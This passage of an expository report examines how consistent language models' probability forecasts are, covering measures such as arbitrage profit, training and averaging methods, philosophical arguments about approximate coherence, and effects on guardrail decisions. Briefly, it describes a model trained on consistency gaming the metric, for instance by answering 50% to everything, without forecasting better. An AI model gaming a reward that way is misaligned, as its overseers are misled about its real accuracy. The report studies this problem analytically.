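A low incoherence score may also reflect overconfidence. Dragonevskiy scored how confident the original models' answers were, with 0 meaning a probability of 0.5 and 1 meaning complete certainty. Qwen2.5-7B scored close to 1 on nearly every type of question. Even the tenth percentile of its scores was at least 0.70, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.95 or 0.05. Its median arbitrage profit was only 0.0001 on the planned measure.

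Near-certainty makes many checks easy to pass. A model that gives 0.99 to one statement and 0.01 to its negation passes the negation check, even if the evidence justifies only 0.6. Qwen models become more coherent as they grow, perhaps partly because they become more certain of everything. SmolLM3-3B did not show this pattern, since it was much more confident about real things than about invented ones. An evaluator can tell the two cases apart only by measuring confidence and calibration as well as incoherence.

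### Training early answers to match later ones

Kim and colleagues designed a loss for a different problem, which is that a model's probabilities drift when it answers the same question repeatedly. They choose two positions among the next six answers, such as the second and the fifth, and simulate several continuations to estimate the model's average probabilities at each. Training then moves the earlier probabilities towards the later ones, which are held fixed. The loss does not use the correct answer. For example, if option A averages 0.5 at the second answer and 0.6 at the fifth, training raises the 0.5 towards 0.6.

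A small loss also provably limits the drift. If the divergence between the earlier and later predictions is at most ε, the probability of any option can shift by at most √(ε/2). A divergence of 0.0002 would limit the drift to at most one percentage point. The theorem assumes that training succeeds at every pair of positions, but in practice training covers only the first six, where most of the drift occurs.

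The loss greatly reduced drift in Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, both on the commonsense questions used for training and on two other sets of multiple-choice questions. The effect on calibration, which Kim and colleagues measured as the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, was less consistent. On all three sets of questions, the trained models had a smaller gap when given five of their own sampled answers in the prompt than the original models did when asked directly.

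But giving the original models five sampled answers also narrowed the gap in some cases. Compared with this stronger baseline, training narrowed the gap for both models on commonsense questions but widened it in three of the other four results. For OLMo on general-knowledge questions, the gap doubled from 0.15 to 0.30. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the method stabilizes a model's probabilities whether or not they are correct.

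### Rewards for consistent forecasts

Reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded outputs more likely, could reward consistency directly. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that forecasters need additional rewards because a model can guess a yes-or-no outcome correctly without reasoning well. It suggests rewarding consistent reasoning and answers to related questions. Andrews proposes the arbitrage profit as a penalty. Andrews and Sarkar add that this penalty scores a set of answers together, whereas the usual rewards score each answer separately and don't encourage a model to consider related events.

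These proposals have no training results, and they could collapse in the same way. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained on consistency could learn to satisfy the metric without forecasting better. A model that answers 50% to everything passes their checks for rewording, negation and expected evidence, but fails their check on conditional probabilities, because those answers imply that the probability of two events together is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, not 0.5. They therefore suggest drawing many kinds of checks at random, or training a second model to write checks that the forecaster is likely to fail.

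### Training on what actually happened

Training on outcomes might improve coherence even without a reward for consistency. The true chances of related events are coherent, so forecasts that get close enough to them must be nearly coherent too. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B on about 52,000 open-ended questions generated from news articles, such as who would become a country's next prime minister, and 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus.

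For an open-ended question, the model gives an answer and a probability q that it is right. It scores 1 − (1 − q)² if it is right and −q² if it is wrong. If its true chance of being right is c, its expected score is

c(1 − (1 − q)²) − (1 − c)q² = 2cq − q²,

which is highest at q = c. The model therefore does best by reporting its true chance of being right. Chandak and colleagues add a separate reward for correct answers, because training on this score alone discouraged the model from exploring answers to hard questions.

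They then tested the model on Paleka and colleagues' consistency checks, using questions about events up to 2028. Average inconsistency on the market-maker metric fell by 15%, from 0.031 to 0.026. It fell by 75% for conjunctions and by 67% for events that imply other events, but rose by 46% for negations, from 0.043 to 0.063. That rise is roughly equivalent to giving both a question and its negation a probability of 0.62 instead of 0.60. On Paleka and colleagues' other metric, which compares inconsistencies with sampling noise, the overall improvement was only 4%.

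Better forecasting can therefore improve coherence on some rules but not others. The negation score may be worse because few of the training questions were yes-or-no questions and the reward never compared a question with its negation. The results come from a single trained model, so some of the differences between rules may be due to chance.

Training on outcomes can make a model overconfident, depending on how the reward is designed. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains that a reward based only on being right or wrong gives a confident error the same score as a cautious wrong guess, so calibration can get worse while accuracy improves. It describes adding a squared-error score as a remedy, as Chandak and colleagues do.

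Even with a good score, the training algorithm can teach a model to report the wrong probability. *AlphaBet* (2026) identifies this problem in GRPO, a common method that generates several answers to a question and compares their rewards. GRPO divides the differences between the rewards by the rewards' standard deviation, which can change the probability that the model learns to report.

Suppose an event has a 90% chance and the model's answers are all close to 0.9. Slightly higher answers score a little better if the event happens and nine times as much worse if it doesn't, because the squared error changes faster when the forecast is far from the outcome. The event is nine times as likely to happen as not, so the two effects balance and the model stays at 0.9. Dividing by the standard deviation makes both score differences the same size, so the more frequent outcome has more influence and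 training pushes the answers towards 1.

Chandak and colleagues left out this division, which removes one cause of overconfidence. However, *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* warns that repeated training on the same outcomes can also push forecasts towards 0% or 100%, because the model learns what happened rather than how likely it was. It recommends measures such as stopping training early.

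### Averaging and correcting answers at run time

Users can also try to reduce incoherence without retraining a model, most simply by averaging several answers. Suppose a model gives probabilities of 0.7 for rain and 0.4 for no rain in one run, and 0.5 and 0.4 in another. The averages, 0.6 and 0.4, are coherent. The arbitrage profit from averaged probabilities is never larger than the average profit from the separate runs, because any set of bets at the averaged prices earns the average of what it would earn in each run, and a bettor who can choose new bets for each run does at least as well.

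However, averaging can only remove inconsistency that varies, which is why it helped GPT-OSS-120B so little in the stock-market study. Averaging over different wordings should help more, up to a limit set by the persistent incoherence. If n is the number of wordings, the typical gap is

√(persistent incoherence² + rewording noise²/n).

Potash's estimates imply that using ten wordings would reduce this gap from 0.54 to 0.20 in log-odds for GLM 5.3, but only from 0.57 to 0.32 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

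Averaging would also remove the disagreement in the two-author example, but the result depends on the mix of wordings. Equal numbers of formal and casual questions give 0.5, while three formal questions for every casual one give 0.6. The model's answers don't determine which mix to use, so someone has to choose it.

A more targeted method is to ask related questions and adjust the answers until they fit. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that does this automatically and returns the adjusted answer to the original question. Its answers can still be inconsistent when someone asks it one of the related questions directly, because it then generates a new set of questions. For example, if a model answers 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a rewording and 0.7 to a rewording of that, the adjusted answers to the first two are about 0.55 and 0.65, which still differ by 0.1. Applying the method repeatedly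 reduces the inconsistency but requires more and more questions.

In tests with GPT-4o-mini, the forecaster became more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, most of all on negation. Its consistency on other rules and its accuracy did not reliably improve. Dragonevskiy obtained similarly mixed results by adjusting Qwen2.5-1.5B's answers to the nearest coherent ones. Accuracy rose from 53% to 61% on statements paired with their negations, but fell from 50% to 47% on statements paired with a rewording.

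### How far the improvements reach

The trader experiments tested new statements, but the same templates generated the training and test questions. Rules that the trader never used provide better evidence of a wider effect. Dragonevskiy tested one such rule by checking whether the models' answers to chained comparisons were consistent with each other. The average profit was 0.0036 for the original Qwen2.5-1.5B, 0.020 after training on facts alone and 0.0015 after training with the trader and the squared-error term. The improvement over training on facts alone appeared in all ten runs. The original model was already almost coherent on this rule, so the main benefit was to prevent the loss of coherence that ordinary fine-tuning would have caused.

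Training with the trader produced no such gain on conjunctions in the first experiment, where the average profit was 0.069 after training and 0.070 in the original model. Dragonevskiy had predicted from the ladder of local coherence that training on pairs of statements would not make groups of three more coherent. The conjunction result fits that prediction, but the result for chained comparisons does not. One explanation is that the benefit spreads to other questions about the same relations, such as "taller than", but not to new logical rules.

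The improvement only partly transferred to new wordings. Dragonevskiy repeated the experiment on Phi-3.5-mini, a model from another family, training it on negations that began "it is not the case that" and testing it on negations that began "it is false that". On the new wording, the median profit was 0.0052 with the trader and 0.126 without. On the wording used in training, the median with the trader was below 0.00001. A median that small suggests that most of the model's answers were very close to 0 or 1.

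Across all the statements with the training wording, Phi's average profit on negations was still 0.076, down from 0.221 without the trader. Since the median was near zero, this average means that the model remained badly inconsistent on a minority of statements, which matter most to someone who relies on individual answers.

The experiments suggest that training can make models approximately coherent on the trained patterns, with some transfer to closely related questions, but they don't show that models become coherent in general. Chandak and colleagues' model improved on more rules, but by smaller amounts, and it did not improve on negation. All the models trained in these studies had at most 8 billion parameters, and nobody has yet tested trader training on freely written text, where the trader would first have to work out which statements are logically related.

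## Whether being closer to coherence is better

Training and averaging can make a model less incoherent, but no method tried so far makes it fully coherent, and no method could do so on hard mathematical questions. So it matters whether a small violation is better than a large one. Philosophers have debated the same question about people, who cannot be fully coherent either.

### The strict view

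On the strict view, coherence is all or nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Ramsey mentioned the threat of a Dutch book only in passing. He thought of the laws of probability as an extension of formal logic to partial beliefs, and in logic even a minor contradiction makes a set of statements inconsistent.

The betting argument leads to the same verdict when stakes are unlimited, because a bettor can make up for a smaller gap by trading more tickets. Suppose the model that gives rain a probability of 0.7 gave "no rain" 0.3001 instead of 0.4. It would lose only 0.0001 on each pair of tickets instead of 0.10, but a bettor who sold it a thousand times as many pairs would make the same profit.

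The strict view puts nearly coherent answers in the same category as wildly incoherent ones, so it gives someone who cannot reach coherence no reason to get closer.

### The graded view

Lyle Zynda argues in *Coherence as an ideal of rationality* (1996) that an unattainable ideal still matters if we can use it to judge which of two imperfect attempts comes closer to it. He compares coherence to the specification for a cylindrical machine part. No lathe can cut a perfect cylinder, but a machinist can still use the specification to judge which parts are better. The comparison depends on rounder parts working better in the machine, so anyone who holds that being closer to coherence is better has to show that less incoherent probabilities also serve their purpose better.

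Julia Staffel has tried to show that being closer to coherence is better. Her paper *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions* (2015) argues that explaining how people can approximate the ideal requires a measure of how incoherent they are overall. Her later book, *Unsettled Thoughts*, distinguishes two kinds of goods, as Jackson recounts in *Settling the Unsettled*. The second-best candidate for a dream job gets nothing, whereas someone learning a language gets some benefit from every improvement. Staffel argues that coherence is like learning a language, because probabilities can get better at guiding action and representing the world without becoming perfectly coherent.

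Her argument about action uses bets with limited stakes. If a bettor may trade at most 100 tickets in total, the answers 0.7 and 0.4 guarantee the bettor a profit of 5, while 0.7 and 0.3001 guarantee only 0.005. Such limits are realistic, since bettors have budgets and the people who rely on a model can restrict how much depends on its answers. The strict view is right about a system that will accept any number of bets, but few systems have to do that.

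### Why a move toward coherence can improve accuracy

The argument from accuracy doesn't need a bettor. Take any probabilities p for rain and q for no rain, and let g be the amount by which their sum exceeds 1. Lowering each by g/2 makes them coherent. If it rains, the squared error falls by

(1 − p)² + q² − (1 − p + g/2)² − (q − g/2)² = g(p + q − 1) − g²/2 = g²/2.

If it stays dry, p and q swap places in the calculation and the result is the same. For the answers 0.7 and 0.4, g is 0.1, so the reduction is 0.005. The proof also works when the two answers sum to less than 1, because g is then negative and both answers rise.

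Pythagoras' theorem explains why the weather makes no difference. The coherent pairs lie on a straight line between the two possible worlds, and the shortest path from the model's answers to this line meets it at a right angle. The squared distance from the answers to either world is therefore the squared length of this path plus the squared distance from the path's endpoint, called the projection, to that world. Moving the answers to the projection removes the squared length of the path, which is the same for both worlds.

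With more events, the coherent set may have corners and faces, but a similar argument works. Suppose that the path to the nearest coherent point made an angle of less than 90 degrees there with the line to some possible world. A small step towards that world would then lead to a coherent point even closer to the model's answers, which is impossible. The angle is therefore at least 90 degrees, and in every world

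squared error after the move ≤ squared error before − squared distance moved.

Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved this kind of result for every continuous proper score. A score is proper if forecasters minimize their expected penalty only by reporting their actual probabilities. For each incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set has a lower total penalty in every possible world under any continuous proper score. No different set does at least as well as a coherent set in every world, because its expected penalty under the distribution behind the coherent set would then be no higher, which would contradict propriety.

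The proof by Predd and colleagues gives each proper score its own measure of distance, a Bregman divergence, which satisfies the same inequality as squared distance. The nearest coherent answers can therefore depend on the score. For the rain answers, squared error and the logarithmic score give different ones. Predd and colleagues also assume that the total penalty is a sum of separate penalties for each event. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) describes later results that replace this assumption with much weaker ones.

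The argument requires a proper penalty. Suppose the penalty is instead the absolute difference between an answer and the truth. The pairs (0.7, 0.4) and (0.65, 0.35) then both have a total penalty of 0.7 if it rains and 1.3 if it does not. No coherent pair does better than (0.7, 0.4) in both cases, because the penalties in the two cases add up to 2 for any pair. But there is a good reason not to judge probabilities by absolute error, which is that it rewards misreporting. In an example from Predd and colleagues, a forecaster who believes that an event has a probability of 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.48 for reporting 0.6 and 0.47 for reporting 0.65.

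The guarantee covers the total error over all the answers, not the error on each one. If it rains, lowering the probability of rain from 0.7 to 0.65 raises the squared error on that question from 0.09 to 0.1225. The squared error on the other question falls by more, from 0.16 to 0.1225, so the total still falls. Someone who will use only the answer about rain is therefore not guaranteed to benefit from the correction.

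These theorems compare incoherent answers with fully coherent ones, but the graded view also requires partial moves toward coherence to be improvements. Glauber De Bona and Staffel supplied this result, which Babic, in *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, describes as an extension of Joyce's theorem to smaller degrees of incoherence. For suitable scores, moving any part of the way along the straight line to the nearest coherent answers reduces incoherence and improves accuracy in every world. For example, moving halfway from (0.7, 0.4) to (0.65, 0.35) gives (0.675, 0.375), which halves the bettor's guaranteed profit and achieves three quarters of the full move's reduction in squared error (0.00375 out of 0.005).

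### The problem of the second best

These results all depend on the probabilities moving in the right direction. The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in the 1950s that when one condition for an optimum cannot be met, satisfying more of the other conditions may make things worse. They called this the problem of the second best. Similarly, repairing one violation of the probability rules can create a larger one elsewhere.

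Correcting one inconsistency can make a model's answers less coherent overall. Suppose a model gives each of ten horses a probability of 0.11 of winning a race that exactly one of them will win, so the ten answers add up to 1.10. In a separate question, it also gives the first horse's jockey a probability of 0.11 of winning. The arbitrage profit is 0.01, because lowering every answer by 0.01 makes them coherent. A user who notices only the total might cut the first horse from 0.11 to 0.01. The ten answers then add up to 1, but the first horse and its jockey differ by 0.10, and the arbitrage profit rises to 0.05. The change also makes the forecast much less accurate if the first horse wins.

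One solution is to correct all the answers together by moving them to the nearest coherent answers. This may be infeasible when there are many questions, but Dragonevskiy proves that a partial correction can still be safe. The answers that satisfy a chosen group of linear rules also form a convex set. This set is larger than the coherent set but still contains every possible world, so the argument about angles applies to it too. Moving to the nearest answers that satisfy the chosen rules therefore lowers the total squared error in every world, even if other rules remain broken.

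In the race, moving to the nearest answers that satisfy the rule about the total lowers each horse's probability by 0.01 and leaves the jockey's at 0.11. This opens a gap of 0.01 between the first horse and its jockey, but the squared error falls by 0.001 whichever horse wins. The squared distance to the fully coherent set also falls, because the answers move closer to every coherent point. So the second-best problem is a good objection to ad hoc repairs, but not to projection judged by squared error. Projection can still reduce the share of answers on the right side of 0.5, as it did in one of Dragonevskiy's tests.

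Even the nearest coherent answers may be a poor choice for someone who has evidence about the truth. Konek's *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value* gives the example of Joshua, who knows that a coin has a 0.2 chance of landing heads but assigns 0.2 to both heads and tails. The nearest coherent pair is (0.5, 0.5), which has a lower squared error however the coin lands. But given what he knows, Joshua should keep 0.2 for heads and raise tails to 0.8.

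Moving towards (0.5, 0.5) could also lead Joshua to worse decisions. In Konek's example, one option pays 3 if the coin lands heads and 4 if it lands tails, and another costs 1 on heads and pays 6 on tails. The second is better whenever the chance of heads is below one third. If the chance is 0.2 and Joshua's probability for heads matches it, he chooses the second option and can expect 4.6. If his probability is 0.5 instead, he chooses the first and can expect only 3.8.

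Joyce replies that a dominating alternative shows that the original answers are flawed, but is not itself a recommendation. He remarks that saying Churchill, in northern Manitoba, has better weather in every season than Vostok, Antarctica, is not recommending Churchill. Staffel likewise presents her theory as a way to evaluate thinkers, not as advice on how they should change their minds, and Jackson finds this restriction disappointing. So for a model, projection is a reasonable default when nobody knows which answer is wrong. If one answer rests on better evidence, the others should move more.

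### Whether incoherence costs anything in practice

Hal Arkes, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig, psychologists who study decision making, object that incoherence seldom harms people. Few people meet a bookmaker who knows all their probabilities and can make them bet on every one. People can also decline a bet or change their minds once they notice that their probabilities conflict. If the losses exist only in thought experiments, people may benefit more from learning about the world than from trying to become more coherent.

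One reply is that a conflict can lead to worse decisions even when nobody tries to exploit it. Konek, building on work by Mark Schervish and others, measures how well a probability guides action by averaging the losses from acting on it over many possible decisions. Suppose someone uses a model's probability of rain, x, to decide whether to buy a ticket that pays 1 if it rains. The ticket's price, t, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and the person buys whenever t is below x. If it rains, the person misses a gain of 1 − t whenever t is above x, which is an average loss of (1 − x)²/2 across all prices. If it stays dry, the person loses t whenever t is below x, which is an average loss of x²/2.

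The average loss from bad decisions is thus half the squared error. If the person makes one such decision using the model's answer about rain and another using its answer about no rain, replacing (0.7, 0.4) with (0.65, 0.35) reduces the total loss, averaged over the prices, by 0.0025 whether or not it rains. Other mixes of decisions give other proper scores, so the theorem of Predd and colleagues applies to them too. Incoherent answers therefore lead to worse decisions, on average, than some coherent alternative would, even when no bettor is looking for conflicts.

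The reply may also explain why the psychologists found so little damage. A saving of 0.0025 on two decisions with stakes of up to 1 would be almost impossible to notice. The saving also depends on ticket prices varying. If every ticket cost 0.50, the person would make the same choices before and after the correction, so it would save nothing. Accuracy usually matters far more than consistency. Someone who answers 0.7 and 0.4 when the true chance of rain is 0.2 loses much more from the inaccuracy than from the inconsistency.

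The objection is weaker for a model that many people can question. A person can decline a strange series of bets, but a model in an automated system answers whatever it is asked. Its answers may also be easy to predict, as GPT-OSS-120B's were in the stock-market study. Someone can search for conflicts among them in advance and ask the questions that expose them. Slight incoherence may do ordinary users little harm, but an adversary can exploit it at the largest stakes the system allows.

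### What approximate coherence guarantees

The value of approximate coherence depends on whether the concern is betting losses or accuracy. For a statement and its negation, the betting loss is proportional to the gap between the sum of their probabilities and 1, while the guaranteed improvement in squared error from making the probabilities coherent is proportional to the square of that gap.

| Gap between the sum and 1 | Guaranteed betting loss per ticket traded | Certain reduction in squared error from projection |
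|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.00005 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.18 |

The last row is Joshua's original pair. Reducing a gap from 0.60 to 0.10 cuts the guaranteed betting loss by about 83% and the guaranteed loss of accuracy by about 97%. Someone worried mainly about accuracy can therefore tolerate small gaps more easily than someone worried about an adversary.

As with the market-maker metric, no alternative answers could guarantee more than the figures in the last column. The squared distance from coherence is therefore the amount of guaranteed accuracy that a model gives up, so a model with a smaller distance gives up less.

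A model whose probabilities are closer to coherence is not necessarily more accurate. Konek compares the incoherent pair (0.2, 0.794) with the coherent pair (0.5, 0.5) for Joshua's coin. The first pair allows a small sure loss, which the second avoids, but its expected squared error is 0.32, compared with 0.50 for the second. The first also guides decisions at least as well, in expectation, for every choice between two options whose payoffs depend on the toss. The theorems support moving from a set of answers towards nearby coherent ones. To rank two unrelated sets by their incoherence, a defender of the graded view must also assume that a smaller guaranteed loss of accuracy is itself a merit. This is plausible when nothing else is known about the answers, but evidence about their accuracy should usually outweigh it.

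The ranking can also change by luck. Babic describes two agents with incoherent opinions about a coin's bias, who both toss the coin once and update by a version of Bayes' rule that preserves their incoherence. The agent who was more coherent before the toss remains so if the coin lands heads, but becomes the less coherent of the two if it lands tails, although neither agent reasoned worse than the other. Babic regards this as a problem for treating closeness to coherence as a measure of rationality, but finds the argument from betting losses compelling. The reversal is less troubling for someone who only wants to limit betting losses, because those losses depend on the answers a model gives now. However, a measurement made before new evidence arrives may not hold afterwards.

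The choice of score can determine which steps count as improvements. Konek considers answers of 0.9 for a statement and 0.2 for its negation under two proper scores, the logarithmic and the spherical. For every 0.01 taken off the first answer, the logarithmic score improves whether the statement is true or false only if the second answer falls by between about 0.009 and 0.020. For the spherical score, the second answer must fall by between about 0.004 and 0.0085. These ranges don't overlap, so no small step is sure to improve both scores. Squared error allows a fall of between 0.005 and about 0.011, which overlaps with each of the other ranges.

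A limit on the arbitrage profit therefore caps the sure loss per ticket, and a limit on the distance associated with a proper score caps the guaranteed loss of accuracy under that score. Neither limits how far the answers are from the truth.

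## How small inconsistencies change conclusions and decisions

Many people draw conclusions from a model's probabilities or let a system act on them. An inconsistency too small to matter in one answer can grow when someone combines several answers. It can also change whether a system acts, if the threshold for acting lies between two conflicting probabilities.

### Doubt along a chain of inference

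Suppose a model works out in steps whether a chemical plant can restart safely. It first concludes that the pressure will stay low, because the valve is closed and a closed valve keeps the pressure low. The next step starts from that conclusion and adds another premise. Even a perfectly coherent model can become less certain as it adds steps.

The doubt about a statement is defined as 1 minus its probability. The conclusion of a valid argument can be false only if at least one premise is false, so the doubt about the conclusion is at most the sum of the doubts about the premises. Patrick Suppes proved this in 1966. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013), it is the first main result of Ernest Adams's probability logic, which studies how uncertainty passes from premises to conclusions.

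Dragonevskiy extends the result to slightly incoherent models. A chain has n steps, and each step combines the previous conclusion with at most m side premises. The doubt about each side premise is at most ε. At any step, the model's doubt about the conclusion may exceed the sum of its doubts about the premises by at most δ, which is the inconsistency allowed per step. Then

doubt about the final conclusion ≤ doubt about the starting statement + n(mε + δ).

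In a ten-step argument with one side premise per step, an initial doubt of 0.01, a doubt of ε = 0.01 about each side premise and an allowed inconsistency of δ = 0.005 per step, doubt about the conclusion can reach 0.01 + 10 × 0.015 = 0.16. For a coherent model, the limit is 0.11. Half a percentage point of inconsistency per step can therefore add five points over the ten steps. The model could assign a probability of 0.84 to a restart being safe, although its own premises support at least 0.89, and still pass the check at every step.

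An evaluator gets a better guarantee by checking the whole chain at once than by checking each step separately. If the three answers in each step are within 0.01 of some coherent set, their errors can total 0.03 per step, so over ten steps incoherence can add 0.30 to the doubt about the final conclusion. If a single coherent set lies within 0.01 of all 21 answers in the chain, incoherence can add at most 0.12, because only the errors in the starting statement, the ten side premises and the final conclusion matter.

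Long chains of reasoning can fail even when the probabilities are coherent. In a lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, each statement that a particular ticket will lose has a probability of 0.99, but together they imply that no ticket will win. Adams and Levine, in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, show that when an argument needs every premise, the sum of the premises' doubts is the best general upper limit on the conclusion's doubt. If each premise has a doubt of ε, ruling out a worthless conclusion requires fewer than 1/ε premises or some redundancy. Assuming that the premises fail independently lowers the coherent limit only slightly in a short chain, from 0.11 to about 0.105 for the eleven premises in the plant example.

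Redundancy helps much more. In Adams and Levine's example, 629 of 1,000 people tell a telephone survey that they are Democrats. The conclusion that exactly 629 are Democrats holds only if every report is right, but the conclusion that at least 600 are still holds if 29 reports are false. Adams and Levine's refined theorem divides the doubt about each premise by the size of the smallest group of premises, including that one, whose removal would break the argument. For "at least 600", that size is 30. If each report has a 0.01 probability of being false, the doubt about "at least 600" is at most 629 × 0.01/30 = 0.21, however the errors are related, while "exactly 629" could have a probability of zero. A safety argument with several separate lines of evidence should withstand small inconsistencies better than one that relies on a single chain of reasoning.

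Dragonevskiy also argues that overconfidence in a conclusion creates an opportunity for a Dutch book, but this is true only when the model's other answers imply an upper limit on the conclusion's probability. The pressure might stay low even with the valve open, so a model that is unsure that the valve is closed but almost certain that the pressure is low may be coherent. A coherence check on such a chain can detect too much doubt about the conclusion but not overconfidence, and overconfidence is the more dangerous error when the conclusion is that something is safe.

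### When the harm is rare

A guardrail is a component that blocks an action when its estimated chance of harm exceeds a limit. Suppose the limit is 0.001, and the model gives the harm a probability of 0.0008 when asked directly. When asked separately about four mutually exclusive routes that cover every way the harm could happen, the model gives each a probability of 0.001. These add up to 0.004, which would block an action that the direct estimate would allow.

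The gap of 0.0032 is well within a tolerance of 0.01. The arbitrage profit is even smaller, at 0.00064, because the correction is spread across five answers. Yet the guardrail would allow the action if it used the direct answer and block it if it used the sum. Over a million such actions, the direct answer implies 800 harmful outcomes and the sum implies 4,000.

The two estimates, 0.0008 and 0.004, have log-odds of about −7.1 and −5.5. This gap of 1.6 is as large as the one between 0.50 and 0.83, and new evidence can turn it into a large gap in probability. Under Bayes' theorem, a given piece of evidence multiplies the odds by the same factor whatever they were before. Suppose a warning sign is 250 times as likely when the harm is coming as when it is not. After the sign appears, a starting probability of 0.0008 becomes 0.17 and one of 0.004 becomes 0.50. The gap in log-odds is still 1.6,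 but the gap in probability has grown from 0.0032 to 0.33.

Conditional probabilities magnify errors for a similar reason. The probability of harm given an alarm is the probability of both harm and an alarm, divided by the probability of an alarm. If the probability of an alarm is 0.01, a joint probability of 0.001 implies a 0.10 probability of harm given an alarm, while 0.003 implies 0.30. Dividing by 0.01 turns a difference of 0.002 into one of 0.20. As in the earlier storm example, such an error adds little to the arbitrage profit. Arbitrage profit is therefore a suitable measure for someone deciding before any alarm, but not for an operator who will consult the model after one has sounded.

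Multiplying conditional probabilities also compounds small errors. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) concerns the chance that a language model produces a specific harmful output. This chance may be between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, which is too small to estimate by running the model many times. One method instead breaks the rare event into a series of less rare stages and multiplies their conditional probabilities. Six stages with a probability of 0.10 each give one in a million. Raising each estimate by only 0.02, to 0.12, triples the result to about three in a million.

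Such errors barely change ordinary scores. If the true chance of harm is 0.004, an estimate of 0.0008 raises the expected squared error by only 0.00001, so training on squared error does little to correct the underestimate. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* proposes a family of proper scores that measure an estimate's error relative to the true probability. These scores stay finite when the estimate is zero, and users can set them to penalize underestimates more heavily than overestimates.

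### When an inconsistency changes a choice

If the guardrail's limit were 0.01 instead of 0.001, it would allow the action under both estimates, and the inconsistency would make no difference. Reason and colleagues study when incoherence over time changes a choice. They consider actions, such as choosing which measurement to collect, that a system takes now but values by the predictions it will make later.

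In the barometer example, the model's answer tonight is that rain has a probability of 0.7, but its morning answer is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.6, an average of 0.75. If it could take a humidity reading instead, it would then be equally likely to answer 0.9 or 0.5. That average is 0.7, the same as tonight's answer, so the model is coherent about the humidity reading but not about the barometer.

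To choose between them, the system estimates how much each reading would tell it about the rain. The usual formulas use entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when an outcome is certain and highest when a yes-or-no event has a probability of 0.5:

- The entropy formula takes the entropy of tonight's prediction and subtracts the average entropy of the morning predictions.
- The mutual-information formula does the same but starts from the entropy of the average morning prediction.
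- The divergence formula measures how far the morning predictions lie, on average, from tonight's.

For a coherent model, all three give the same number. Here they do not:

| Formula | Barometer | Humidity reading |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.112 | 0.102 |
| Mutual information | 0.063 | 0.102 |
| Divergence | 0.069 | 0.102 |

A system using the entropy formula would choose the barometer, while one using either of the other formulas would choose the humidity reading. The entropy formula overstates the barometer's value because it counts the predictable shift from 0.7 to 0.75 as information. The divergence formula also counts some of the shift, but its error grows with the square of the shift and is only 0.006 here, compared with 0.049 for the entropy formula.

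Reason and colleagues call a model "action coherent" for a decision if the choice stays the same when the average future prediction replaces the current one throughout the formula. For the entropy formula, this replacement gives the mutual-information formula and changes the choice, so the model is not action coherent here. If both readings had the same average morning prediction of 0.75, the replacement would change both values equally and would not affect the choice. Whether the choice changes therefore depends on how the shift varies between options and how close the options are, as well as on the size of the shift. The replacement does not necessarily make the model more accurate, since 0.75 may be further from the truth than 0.7.

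Reason and colleagues tested how much incoherence matters by giving a statistical model 25 measurements and letting it choose 100 more, one at a time, from a pool of 1,000. The model's updates were incoherent because it ignored correlations between its parameters. Across 100 simulated problems, they compared its predictions with those it made from measurements chosen by exact Bayesian calculation. They scored predictions by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Average log loss was higher by 0.270 when the model chose measurements with the entropy formula, 0.156 when the choices were random and 0.008 when it used the mutual-information formula.

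The model and its starting data were the same each time, and the choice of formula should have made no difference, but one formula left the model worse off than choosing measurements at random. On average, only 13 of the 100 measurements chosen with the entropy formula were also chosen with the mutual-information formula. Using updates on a random tenth of the pool to make the predictions behind these choices coherent removed 95% of the extra loss. When the measurements were much less noisy, however, even the mutual-information formula did no better than random choice, because the model's estimates of its own uncertainty were badly wrong.

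A second experiment tested eight approximate methods, most of them ways of estimating a neural network's uncertainty. Each method was used to choose one of ten batches of data in each of 1,000 simulated problems. Depending on the method, the entropy and mutual-information formulas led to different choices in 26% to 80% of problems, and the divergence and mutual-information formulas did so in 1% to 20%. With exact Bayesian calculation, the formulas always led to the same choice. The entropy and mutual-information choices differed most often in close decisions, 74% of the time when the best option's lead was smallest relative to the distortion from incoherence and 6% of the time when it was largest.

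When the formulas led to different decisions, the average loss of accuracy depended mainly on how accurate the method's predictions were to begin with. Across the eight methods, this loss had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the inaccuracy of the predictions, but only 0.24 with the incoherence ratio, which compares the predictable shift in a model's predictions with their spread. For example, two methods had almost the same ratio, but the formulas led to different choices in 80% of decisions for one, with an average loss of 0.030 per disagreement, and in 26% for the other, with an average loss of 0.0035. The second method was much more accurate to begin with. The entropy formula led to worse choices on average for every method, but to the better choice in 37% to 49% of disagreements.

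Reason and colleagues conclude that incoherence is a sign that decisions may change, but that it doesn't measure the resulting damage. Their experiments used small models and simulated data, and the worst result of a bad choice was a less useful batch of data. The finding may not apply to a guardrail, where one wrong decision can be very harmful even if the model is accurate on average.

### Choosing the question to get the answer

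Someone who wants a particular answer can look for a question that produces it. A developer who wants the risky action approved can ask about the harm directly and report 0.0008, while a critic can ask about the four routes and report 0.004. Both report truthfully what the model answered. If only one of these figures reaches the guardrail, a coherence check has nothing to compare it with.

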